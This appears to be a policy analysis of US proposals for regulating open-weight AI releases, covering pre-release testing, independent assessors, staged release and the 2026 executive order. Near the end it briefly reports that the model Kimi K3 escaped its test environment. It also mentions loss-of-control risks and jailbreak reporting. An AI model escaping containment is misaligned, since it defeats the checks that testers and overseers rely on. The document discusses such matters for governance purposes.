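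Senate negotiators still disagreed in September over who should run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They were drafting a bill that would let the government block releases and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts.

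### OpenAI's blueprint and the missed deadline

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. This would be a release mandate rather than a licence, because CAISI could not block a model and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline.

The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a gate constrains releases only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate models. Suppose an evaluation takes one team 28 days, the deadline is 30 days, and CAISI has four teams. If six developers submit models on the same day, CAISI can finish only four evaluations in time, and the other two models may be released untested. Two more teams would let CAISI test all six. But if an evaluation takes one team 40 days, adding teams helps only if several can share the work on a single model.

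Developers could make the deadline harder to meet by providing access slowly, or by limiting it, as Moonshot's hosting of Kimi K3 did. A statute could prevent this by starting the evaluation period only when the testers have the weights running, much as the review period under merger law starts only when the forms are complete.

A missed deadline also matters more when the weights are open, because the developer cannot recall them after a late finding. Congress could let a developer launch a closed service at the deadline but give CAISI one fixed-length extension before open weights are released.

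Some problems would remain even with more money. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that experts have no agreed way to measure some of the dangers the blueprint covers, such as loss of control over a model, and that CAISI would develop the missing tests with the firms it was measuring. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined. It would override state AI laws, which Congress can do quickly, but a working federal system could take years to build, and until then companies would have neither state rules nor federal ones. OpenAI relies on liability to give the evaluation consequences, but offers only a single principle on liability.

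In September OpenAI asked Congress for rules that may be stronger than those in the June blueprint. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted common protocols for independent assessment and mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so this would extend testing beyond what the model could help a criminal do. The word "gate" suggests that a model that failed could not be released, which would be a licence if someone other than the developer graded the test. Stanciuc's description also fits a weaker reading, in which the developer only has to finish the evaluation before release, as in the June blueprint.

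### Anthropic, Third Way and the power to block

Anthropic wants mandatory testing for capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, Amodei argues that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and that lawmakers shouldn't decide this in advance. Amodei also disputes the open letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building a defence would take years at best. If that is right, officials who learn of the danger only after a model is published have little chance of building a defence in time.

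Anthropic has given different answers about what should happen to a model that fails. It published a framework in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the framework borrows from aviation regulation and lets the government block or reverse a deployment. Only the power to block, which is a veto, would matter for open weights.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and that leaked in October, would give the government much less power. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to stop a model, and that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators. The threshold is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic Quietly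 Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

This is close to merger law, where an agency must also persuade a judge, and it would leave the ordinary decision to publish with the developer. Critics say the draft tilts the case against the government. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of failing to block the model. This omission is more serious for an open model because the first ruling may be the only one that matters, whereas the government could return to court with better evidence against a closed model.

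After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Third Way's memo goes further than the draft. Sexton wants a rule against releasing any model that fails its review, but says the aim isn't to give the government a standing veto, because the White House already has one in practice. But such a rule amounts to licensing. It would improve on the Fable 5 episode if officials had to apply the same tests to everyone and explain their decisions.

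Sexton also asks that decisions be reversible where possible, though with open weights only a decision to block release can be reversed. The memo's example is a reason for caution about licensing, because an administration that used export controls arbitrarily could do the same with a licensing power. A statute would, however, give the developer better grounds for a challenge.

Other campaigners think the greater danger is letting companies write the rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. They argued that companies' voluntary openness goes only as far as the companies allow.

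### What the bills would require

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part in order to deploy an advanced AI system, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill treats release outside the developer's custody as deployment, which includes publishing weights. It would not require a system to pass the tests, so it stops short of a licence unless the department could hold a model back by keeping the tests unfinished.

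The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) handles open weights more explicitly. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the original version, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Releasing the weights of a model already in closed use counts as a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Assuming Muse Spark 1.2 used enough computing power to qualify, Meta would have had to publish one report at the closed launch in August and probably another for the open weights in October.

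The bill's duties depend on the developer's size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it, including the results of its risk assessments.
- A developer that also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework.
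- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it must also retain a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate.

The top tier would include Meta but probably not Mistral, Moonshot or Z.ai, so some of the leading open-weight developers would not face the most thorough review. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if a small company published an unusually dangerous model, Congress would have to pass another law to bring companies like it under the IVO requirement.

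For open weights, the bill's main weakness is timing. The developer may publish its report at the same time as it deploys the model, and the IVO has to report only once every six months. If an IVO reports on 1 January and the company publishes new weights on 1 March, the next scheduled report could come as late as July. The IVO must send a supplementary report within seven days if it decides that a new model has invalidated its earlier conclusions, and officials can order an extra assessment at any time, but the bill doesn't require either before the weights come out. Congress could fix this by making the developer file its report, say, 30 days before publishing weights.

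The consequences of a bad result depend on its severity. The IVO sends its report to both the government and the developer at the same time. The developer must say within 14 days how it will respond, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model.

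The first suspension lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. These orders are narrow vetoes, and the Secretary can issue them without going to court first. They resemble the FDA's power to put a drug trial on hold. Otherwise, the FRONTIER Act is a release mandate, since developers need no approval to publish.

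An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It does not bind a stranger who has already downloaded the weights, so it fully protects the public only if it comes before publication.

The bill is also not quite consistent on whether a developer can defend a release by arguing that rival models are just as dangerous. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so a developer could not excuse a release by pointing to what people can get from another chatbot. But the part of the definition on weapons covers only "assistance that is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from any published model is publicly available.

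*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals that Congress had by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, still relies on IVOs and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is full licensing.

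The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would in effect require a licence, because models would have to meet government standards and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs put more stress on a narrower emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" when it announced the outline in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer was still asking for comments on the text, so the balance between the two powers could change.

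| Bill | Who tests | What could stop a release | Is it a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Department of Energy | Refusing to take part | No, unless unfinished tests can delay release |
| Original FRONTIER Act | IVOs, for the largest developers | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | No, apart from the emergency veto |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | IVOs | Government power to block dangerous models | No, apart from the power to block |
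| SAFE AI Act draft | Government staff inside companies | Commerce Secretary, applying government standards | In effect |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Lack of approval | Yes |

Neither the Jacobs announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions open weights. The definition of release matters as much as the choice of tester, because a law that defined release as offering a service to customers could fail to cover a developer that only posts files for download. The original FRONTIER Act's wording avoids that gap.

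### Assessor supply and independence

A requirement to hire an assessor has little effect until assessors are available. Under the original FRONTIER Act, officials have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers must retain an IVO starting a year after officials license the first one with room for a client. Even if officials licensed a firm on the day the rules came out, developers might not need one until about 18 months after the law passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to come into force, according to Hashim and colleagues, though the emergency power would apply almost immediately. At the rate in the RAND survey, developers would publish about 40 more families of open-weight models in those 18 months.

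The delay makes sense because a duty that began before any qualified firm existed would either halt releases or produce worthless audits. But Congress could shorten the delay for open-weight models by having CAISI test the few strongest ones until private firms were ready. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

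A developer that can choose its assessor may choose a lenient one. Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny. A lab that got a bad report could still hire a different evaluator the next year. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

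The original FRONTIER Act gives IVOs more reason to be strict. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. An IVO can lose its licence if models it verified turn out not to be adequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Each report also goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot vet it first, as OpenAI did with METR's account of gpt-oss.

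The developer would still choose its IVO, however. A stronger rule would have developers pay a fee to the government, which would then assign the assessor. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration, so Congress would mostly be extending an existing mechanism. Assignment would also help small open-weight developers, which might struggle to attract a firm that could earn more from Google.

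Even a good IVO would have to trust some of what a developer told it, since the audits that Brundage and colleagues describe as able to rule out deception are not yet feasible. With open weights, the assessor can at least test the files that the public will receive. Anyone who downloads them can repeat the tests and expose a careless audit, but only after the weights are released.

Some companies have agreed to hire auditors though no law requires them to. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each promised to have an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date they are to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board-level review.

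The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. It could cover open-weight releases, since Meta and OpenAI have both published weights and an auditor could choose to examine how they decide to do so. But none of the deadlines is tied to a release, so Meta could hire an auditor on 31 December, publish a new model's weights the next day before the auditor had tested anything, and still keep its promise. The six companies do not include Amazon (the developer of Ergo), Mistral or any of the Chinese developers.

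## Staged release as a legal duty

An outside evaluator sees a model for a few weeks and has to guess how people will use it. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and learns from actual use at each step, which removes some of the guessing. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how the company published the four models over nine months.

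| Date in 2019 | Weights published | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text |

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It saw people discuss misusing the model, but they showed little technical skill and OpenAI found no direct misuse. OpenAI thought press coverage of the first release had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The company could not rule out misuse by state-backed groups, which are much harder to observe.

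Four universities and institutes studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell showed people hand-picked fake news stories generated by the model. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, similar to real New York Times articles. A follow-up found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the two middle ones, so the last three months of delay probably withheld little additional capability. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly began to produce text reflecting each ideology, and that fine-tuning made its text much harder for an existing detector to catch.

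The delay did not stop others from replicating GPT-2. Before OpenAI published the largest version, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish another replica but decided against it after talking to researchers. OpenAI acknowledged that secrecy would not stop a motivated group from replicating the model once the company had described it and released the smaller versions.

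Some researchers thought that withholding the model hurt defenders. Rowan Zellers and colleagues built a similar model, Grover, and found that its largest version could identify Grover's own text with 92% accuracy. They argued for releasing large generators to help people detect fakes. OpenAI's results partly contradict this. A detector built on a different kind of model consistently beat one built on a GPT-2 of equivalent capacity, so defenders may not have needed the generator.

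A longer-term complaint is that GPT-2's staged release made it more acceptable to withhold models. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found that developers restricted access to language models more often after GPT-2. But large companies were also building more of these models, and had commercial reasons to keep them closed.

### What each stage can teach

Solaiman sorts release options into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. A hosted model answers prompts on a website. A programming interface lets users automate their queries and sometimes fine-tune the model. A downloadable model can run anywhere, and a fully open one comes with the training data and code that others need to replicate it. Staged release is an odd item on this list because it is a way of moving a model through the other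 levels.

Even with a staged release, a developer cannot undo the first public download of a model's weights. With a hosted model, a developer can expand access gradually, as OpenAI did with the closed model GPT-5.6, and restrict it again if something goes wrong. Staging the release of GPT-2 made each irreversible step smaller, but OpenAI still could not recall any version once it was out.

The developer therefore has to learn as much as possible before that step, and what it can learn depends on the access it gives researchers. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published studies and interviewed researchers to find out what access different kinds of research require. Most tests of a model's abilities need only repeated queries, preferably after fine-tuning. But some abilities appear only in the largest models, so testing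 a smaller version cannot reveal them.

| Stage | Can the developer reverse it? | What it can teach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Yes | What customers attempt, including misuse | Kimi K3, for 11 days |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes | What further training adds, and whether well-meaning customers weaken the safeguards | Fine-tuning services for closed models |
| Vetted holders of the weights | Only by contract | The results of worst-case fine-tuning, and how the model works internally | Some of GPT-2's research partners |
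| Smaller versions | No | What the public builds with the weights, and some of the harm that follows | GPT-2's first three sizes; GLM-5.3 Flash |
| General publication | No | How people use the full model, too late to withhold it | GPT-2 in November 2019 |

Hosted fine-tuning should be used more. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) recommend it in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* as a way to support more uses of a model while keeping access reversible. It also gives the developer a record of what people tried to train the model to do.

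The order of the stages is fairly uncontroversial. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing research papers first, then opening an API, and releasing weights last. Z.ai also released the weights last for GLM-5.3.

### Writing the stages into law

A statute would first have to say which models must go through stages. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, sort models into three zones. Developers can publish a green-zone model immediately, because even a maliciously fine-tuned copy would pose little risk. A yellow-zone model calls for staged or restricted release. A red-zone model stays unpublished until it passes a new evaluation. This framework is voluntary. A law could require staged or restricted release for yellow-zone models without creating a licensing system, but it would create one if officials administered the red zone.

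The law also has to define each stage. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, which summarises a meeting of about 40 specialists, reports that the field has no shared working definition of access. Kembery and colleagues offer a usable one that covers what the developer shares, what people may do with it, and who those people are. "Vetted access" might then mean that at least ten organisations independent of the developer hold the full weights and may fine-tune them.

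The evidence needed to move to the next release stage can take two forms. A completion rule requires the developer to run specified tests, report the results and answer questions about them. An outcome rule requires the results to be good enough. Only the completion rule clearly leaves the decision to publish with the developer. An outcome rule based on incidents also gives developers a reason not to look for them.

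Whatever form the law takes, developers need to know the criteria before they start. Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria for widening or narrowing access and for withholding a model. OpenAI had nothing so definite for GPT-2 and called in its report for principled frameworks for such decisions. The White House was less open still, with no plans to publish the framework for its voluntary review of frontier models, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

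Somebody then has to judge the evidence. OpenAI did this itself for GPT-2, which is simple but leaves a company assessing a product it wants to release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access. A legislature could also have the board check whether the developer's evidence is complete, but letting it decide whether the results are good enough would turn the scheme into a licence.

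The law also needs to limit how long each stage can last. Solaiman notes that no standard period exists and that substantial research takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) favoured small delays and testing in proportion to the risk, with a policy bias towards openness. A nine-month staged release like GPT-2's would be hard to justify now. UK AISI found open models only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so a competitor outside the law's reach could well publish an equivalent model before the last stage. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that the United States could cede the open-weight ecosystem to China, and long stages that bound only American developers would increase that risk.

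Finally, the law has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually will be for a capable model. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning that ruling out the next level of dangerous capability "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods. Under a release mandate, the developer must be allowed to advance when the time limit expires, even if the evidence is inconclusive. The default could still vary by stage. Moving from hosted use to hosted fine-tuning is reversible, so doubt should not delay it for long. One extension to answer a specific question is easier to defend before the first public download.

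### A stage with no time limit

To see why the time limit matters, suppose a law requires two stages before publication: hosted use, then vetted access to the weights. The developer may leave each stage when a board finds that the evidence shows the next one is safe.

A developer opens its hosted service on 1 January 2027. After 60 days the board has seen no serious incident, but it points out, correctly, that criminals avoid monitored services. It asks for another 60 days of tests, and those leave some doubt too. If each 60-day round has a chance p of satisfying the board, the average stay at a stage is:

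average stay = 60 ÷ p days

| Chance of satisfying the board in each round | Average stay at one stage | Average time to publication | Chance of still being in the first stage after six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 120 days | 240 days | 2% |
| 1 in 5 | 300 days | 600 days | 26% |
| 1 in 20 | 1,200 days | 2,400 days | 74% |

If tests can never show that a model is safe, and the board reads the statute literally, p is zero and the model stays in the first stage permanently. The board can produce this result without refusing a release or acting in bad faith. The developer then has no refusal to appeal against, and in that respect is worse off than an applicant for a licence. Even a company seeking approval for a new drug is entitled to a decision or the offer of a hearing within 180 days.

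Suppose the law limits each stage to 60 days, plus one 30-day extension if the board identifies a specific gap in the evidence. The developer would have to wait until 30 June 2027 at the latest, 180 days after launch, before publishing. An official who finds a serious danger before then would have to persuade a court to stop the release, if the law provides for that. The limit would also help the scheme survive a constitutional challenge, because staging without one works much like a licence.

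### The Centre for Future Generations' scheme

Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose release tiers in which a model's openness depends on demonstrated safety. Most models would remain free to download. A frontier model that exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank supplies health data to approved scientists. Others could experiment in a "sandbox", a hosted environment that does not expose the weights.

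Government AI safety institutes would lead work on thresholds and testing methods, and developers would have to follow the resulting standards before release. A model that its developer could not release safely "must not be released at all". Özcan and colleagues accept that this might leave most of the world without access to some models.

As written, the scheme falls between a release mandate and a licence. It goes further than a mandate because it forbids some releases whatever the developer decides, but it does not name an authority that must approve each release, as a licence would. It most resembles a product-safety rule that bans unsafe goods and leaves sellers to judge whether their goods are safe, at the risk of later punishment.

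Punishment after release cannot retrieve published weights, so a government that took the ban seriously would want to check models before release. That check would be a licence, and a demanding one, because existing tests cannot prove that a model is safe.

The scheme also sets no limit on how long a model can be kept in any tier. Özcan and colleagues say the tiers could become less restrictive as methods for tracing and watermarking models improve, but a developer whose model was limited to credentialed researchers could not know when that would happen.

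A legislature could turn the scheme into a release mandate by keeping the tiers, requiring specified tests instead of proof of safety, and limiting how long a model stays in each tier. Developers and users could then predict when a model would be published, but the public would lose the promise that an unsafe model stays private, which is the part Özcan and colleagues care about most.

### Who gets vetted

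Any stage limited to vetted users will tend to favour established institutions. OpenAI's agreements for GPT-2 took extensive negotiation. Partners had to report every four weeks and submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. The agreements tightly limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited. A university with a legal department might accept such terms, but an independent researcher would be rash to. The students who replicated GPT-2 might not have counted as credentialed researchers.

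Staged release also leaves out people outside academia. Kembery and colleagues point out that restricting fine-tuning could hurt speakers of languages that models handle poorly, who rely on others to adapt models for them. Developers who choose their own testers can also exclude critics. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* notes that auditors may seem at risk of losing early access if they share unflattering results.

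Most of the replies would take the choice away from the developer. The neutral board would do this, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) calls on policymakers to create an independently mediated programme for researchers. OpenAI suggested vetting people once for several models, as some genomics databases do, which would spare small groups repeated negotiations. Compulsory access also has a legal precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data, as NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* notes.

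These measures would make vetting fairer but less secure, because each additional holder of the weights is another possible source of a leak. A board would face criticism whether it admitted more small groups or restricted access to fewer groups. A time limit makes the choice less important, since being excluded for 60 days is a nuisance, while years of exclusion can end a research project.

Some excluded researchers would struggle to use the weights anyway. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least $200,000 worth of chips, excluding servers. Renting computing power is cheaper at first, but a small group may benefit more from a subsidised hosted service that allows fine-tuning than from a place on the list of vetted holders.

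## Government consultation windows and early access for defenders

A consultation window gives officials and defenders, such as software companies and hospitals, early access to a model so that they can prepare. It differs from a staged release, which gives outsiders early access so that the developer can learn from what they find. The United States set up a voluntary window in 2026, apparently for closed models only, and it ran into several problems that a compulsory window for open weights would also face.

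### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
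2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also defends government networks, decides which models have reached that level. Developers can ask about a model they are still building.
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access in order to improve security, especially that of critical infrastructure.

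The 30-day window is for the government. Outside defenders get access afterwards, and the order does not specify how long they should have the model before its public release. The order also requires testing only for hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen.

Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official later described the order as barring such a requirement. The clause is narrower than that, since it only withholds authority under this section, and another clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer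 could not use it to hold officials to the 30 days.

Separately, the order directs the Treasury, with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws, confirms them and coordinates the distribution of fixes. Companies join voluntarily. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

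An earlier draft of the order allowed a window of up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR's Sean Cooksey called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the industry in what was otherwise practically the same document. The final figure looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long it takes to test a model or patch a computer.

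### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, cutting off foreign users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the controls but had to take both models offline. Officials eased the restrictions around the start of July, according to DW.

Meanwhile, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which measures whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why OpenAI could proceed when the developer of Mythos 5 could not. There may have been a good reason, since one benchmark score does not measure everything a model can do or who can access it. But the government gave no explanation, which made it hard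 for other developers to predict what would get a model blocked.

Next, officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which it had been previewing to the government for about a month. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which would leave the choice of customers with OpenAI. The general launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

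Although the August framework did not yet exist, the launch closely followed the order's sequence, with about a month for the government and then two weeks for selected partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" in a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The company also complained that such limits keep the best tools from cyber defenders and others, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*.

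The White House official denied that this was a licence, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, disagrees. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it argues that OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market and could not safely refuse. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

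The timing fits that interpretation but does not prove it. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Even so, a developer's right to publish when the window closes is worth little if an agency can punish the developer for publishing. A statute could protect that right by requiring officials to go to court to stop a release after the deadline, instead of using export controls that Congress wrote for other purposes.

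### The framework and its exemption

The administration presented its finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios obtained the outline from people briefed on the meetings (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework covers frontier models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Several officials, rather than a single office, share the work. The administration encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to act on them.

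The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Hess described the exemption as applying to open-weight models made by US companies, while Axios reported no such limit. It is also unclear how the framework treats a closed model that is later opened. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed service the day after the White House meeting and published its weights in October. If only the first launch counts, the government would review such a model as a closed product and might never consider what people could do with the weights.

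Officials were already telling industry that they might include open models later, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). By 13 August, WIRED was reporting that the White House would almost certainly widen the framework within months. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, an official told the magazine that the framework would cover open models once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

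A fixed level of capability avoids the moving baseline that weakens marginal-risk tests, but officials still need to decide how to measure it. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored slightly above Mythos 5 on CyberGym but far below the leading closed models at turning flaws into attacks. Depending on the test, it had either reached the proposed level in August or was well short of it. Because the government's benchmarks are classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model has reached the level.

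Policy then moved to a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting, the task force discussed no new laws or rules but commissioned a report on AI risks that will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. It is also building a system for labs to give early warning of breaches and jailbreaks.

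On 3 December the White House published the dates by which six companies will hire auditors and adopt internal controls. Stan notes that these pledges remain voluntary. The administration does not appear to have announced the change that WIRED described. As far as the public record shows, in early December a US developer could still publish the weights of any model, however capable, without showing it to the government first.

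### Arguments over the exemption

A consultation window can be useful for open-weight models even though anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. Tech Brew suggests that this makes a government safety review fairly toothless, especially a voluntary one, which is one argument for exempting open weights. That is a good objection to a review that checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests. But a consultation window mainly produces knowledge of the model's capabilities and repairs to vulnerable systems, and a patched server stays patched even if someone modifies the model. If anything, the repairs are more important when safeguards can be removed.

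Supporters of the exemption also worry about competition with China. A voluntary American framework depends on cooperation, and the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Including open weights might therefore delay only American developers. Such delays would work against the aims of the administration, whose national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, promotes American open models as a top choice around the world, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

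But the exemption might also hurt American open-weight developers. Some officials told WIRED that if only closed models can earn official recognition, businesses may avoid open ones even when they are cheaper, which would discourage companies from developing open models. They conceded that a 30-day test could also hold the technology back. An optional review would address the first concern without imposing the delay on every developer.

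A better argument for the exemption is that closed models usually reach a given capability first. Open models trail by several months, so by the time one is released, officials will normally have examined a closed model with similar skills, and defenders will have started preparing. This argument holds only if the first review led to repairs, and it fails for an open model that is unusually good at something. Under the exemption, officials would also not learn how much fine-tuning adds, since reviewing a closed product gives them no reason to test that.

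MacCarthy argues against the exemption mainly on grounds of consistency, because publishing a model's weights is a separate business decision that does not make the model safer. MacCarthy notes that cybersecurity researchers say Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not intrude on anyone else's systems. MacCarthy also cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model without guardrails to explain how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, which it did. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked, so the example is better evidence of missing safeguards than of dangerous capability.

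MacCarthy also wants to ban models that fail their assessments, and this part of the proposal is licensing. The reply to the objection that a ban cannot stop copies circulating is that most people get weights through sites such as Hugging Face or run them on American cloud services, both of which US law can reach. A ban would push a model into the underground markets where stolen credit cards are sold. That would deter businesses and many amateurs, but well-resourced attackers already buy there.

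The remaining argument concerns diplomacy. If the United States required safety testing for any model sold in its market, open or closed, foreign or domestic, it would have something to offer China in talks on AI risk. MacCarthy says the United States gives this up by exempting open weights.

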